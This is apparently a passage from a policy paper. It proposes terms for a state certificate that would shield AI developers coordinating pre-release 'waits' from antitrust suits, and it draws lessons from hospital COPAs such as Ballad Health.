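| Give no credit for filing reports | Ballad earned points for reporting poor results | Evidence from Ballad's scores |
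| Give the supervisor full access, and let only the supervisor decide what to withhold from the public | Tennessee relies on Ballad for most of its data on access to care | Evidence from Ballad and from METR's work at Anthropic |
| Measure each new model against the last one that completed a wait | Mission could change its measured costs without changing its care | Analogy |
| Pay for an independent estimate of harm before approval | The Ballad applicants told Virginia they foresaw no harm | Analogy |
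| Collect the full cost of supervision in advance | West Virginia halved its regulator's funding | Analogy |
| Apply the original test to every amendment, whether it lengthens or shortens the wait | Tennessee lowered Ballad's pass mark | Analogy |
| Let customers and excluded developers challenge the certificate in court | Only a competitor's lawsuit stopped Prisma's expansion | Analogy, from one case |

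Some of these rules need more detail to work. When the certificate expires, a company partway through a wait should be free to stop waiting, but the supervisor should publish which companies did. Participants should send their test results only to the supervisor, unless a flaw in one model could affect the others. The certificate should also end automatically if two of the companies merge or one buys a large stake in another, so that a temporary agreement cannot lead to a lasting monopoly like the one in Asheville.

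The second rule matters most, because the worst hospital outcomes came when hospitals kept their market power after state supervision ended. It also costs the state little. Full coverage is more expensive because inspectors would have to examine overseas sites and outside contractors, and some foreign governments might not allow inspections. If the state cannot inspect a site, the terms could forbid the company from sending the new model there during the wait.

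Strict rules might also leave the state with no applicants. Hospitals once avoided COPAs, apparently for that reason, and Alder, Birch and Cedar would make a similar calculation. If they thought the risk of an antitrust suit was small, they would coordinate without a certificate or not coordinate at all. A state could attract them with easier terms, but its supervision would then be too weak to justify granting them immunity.
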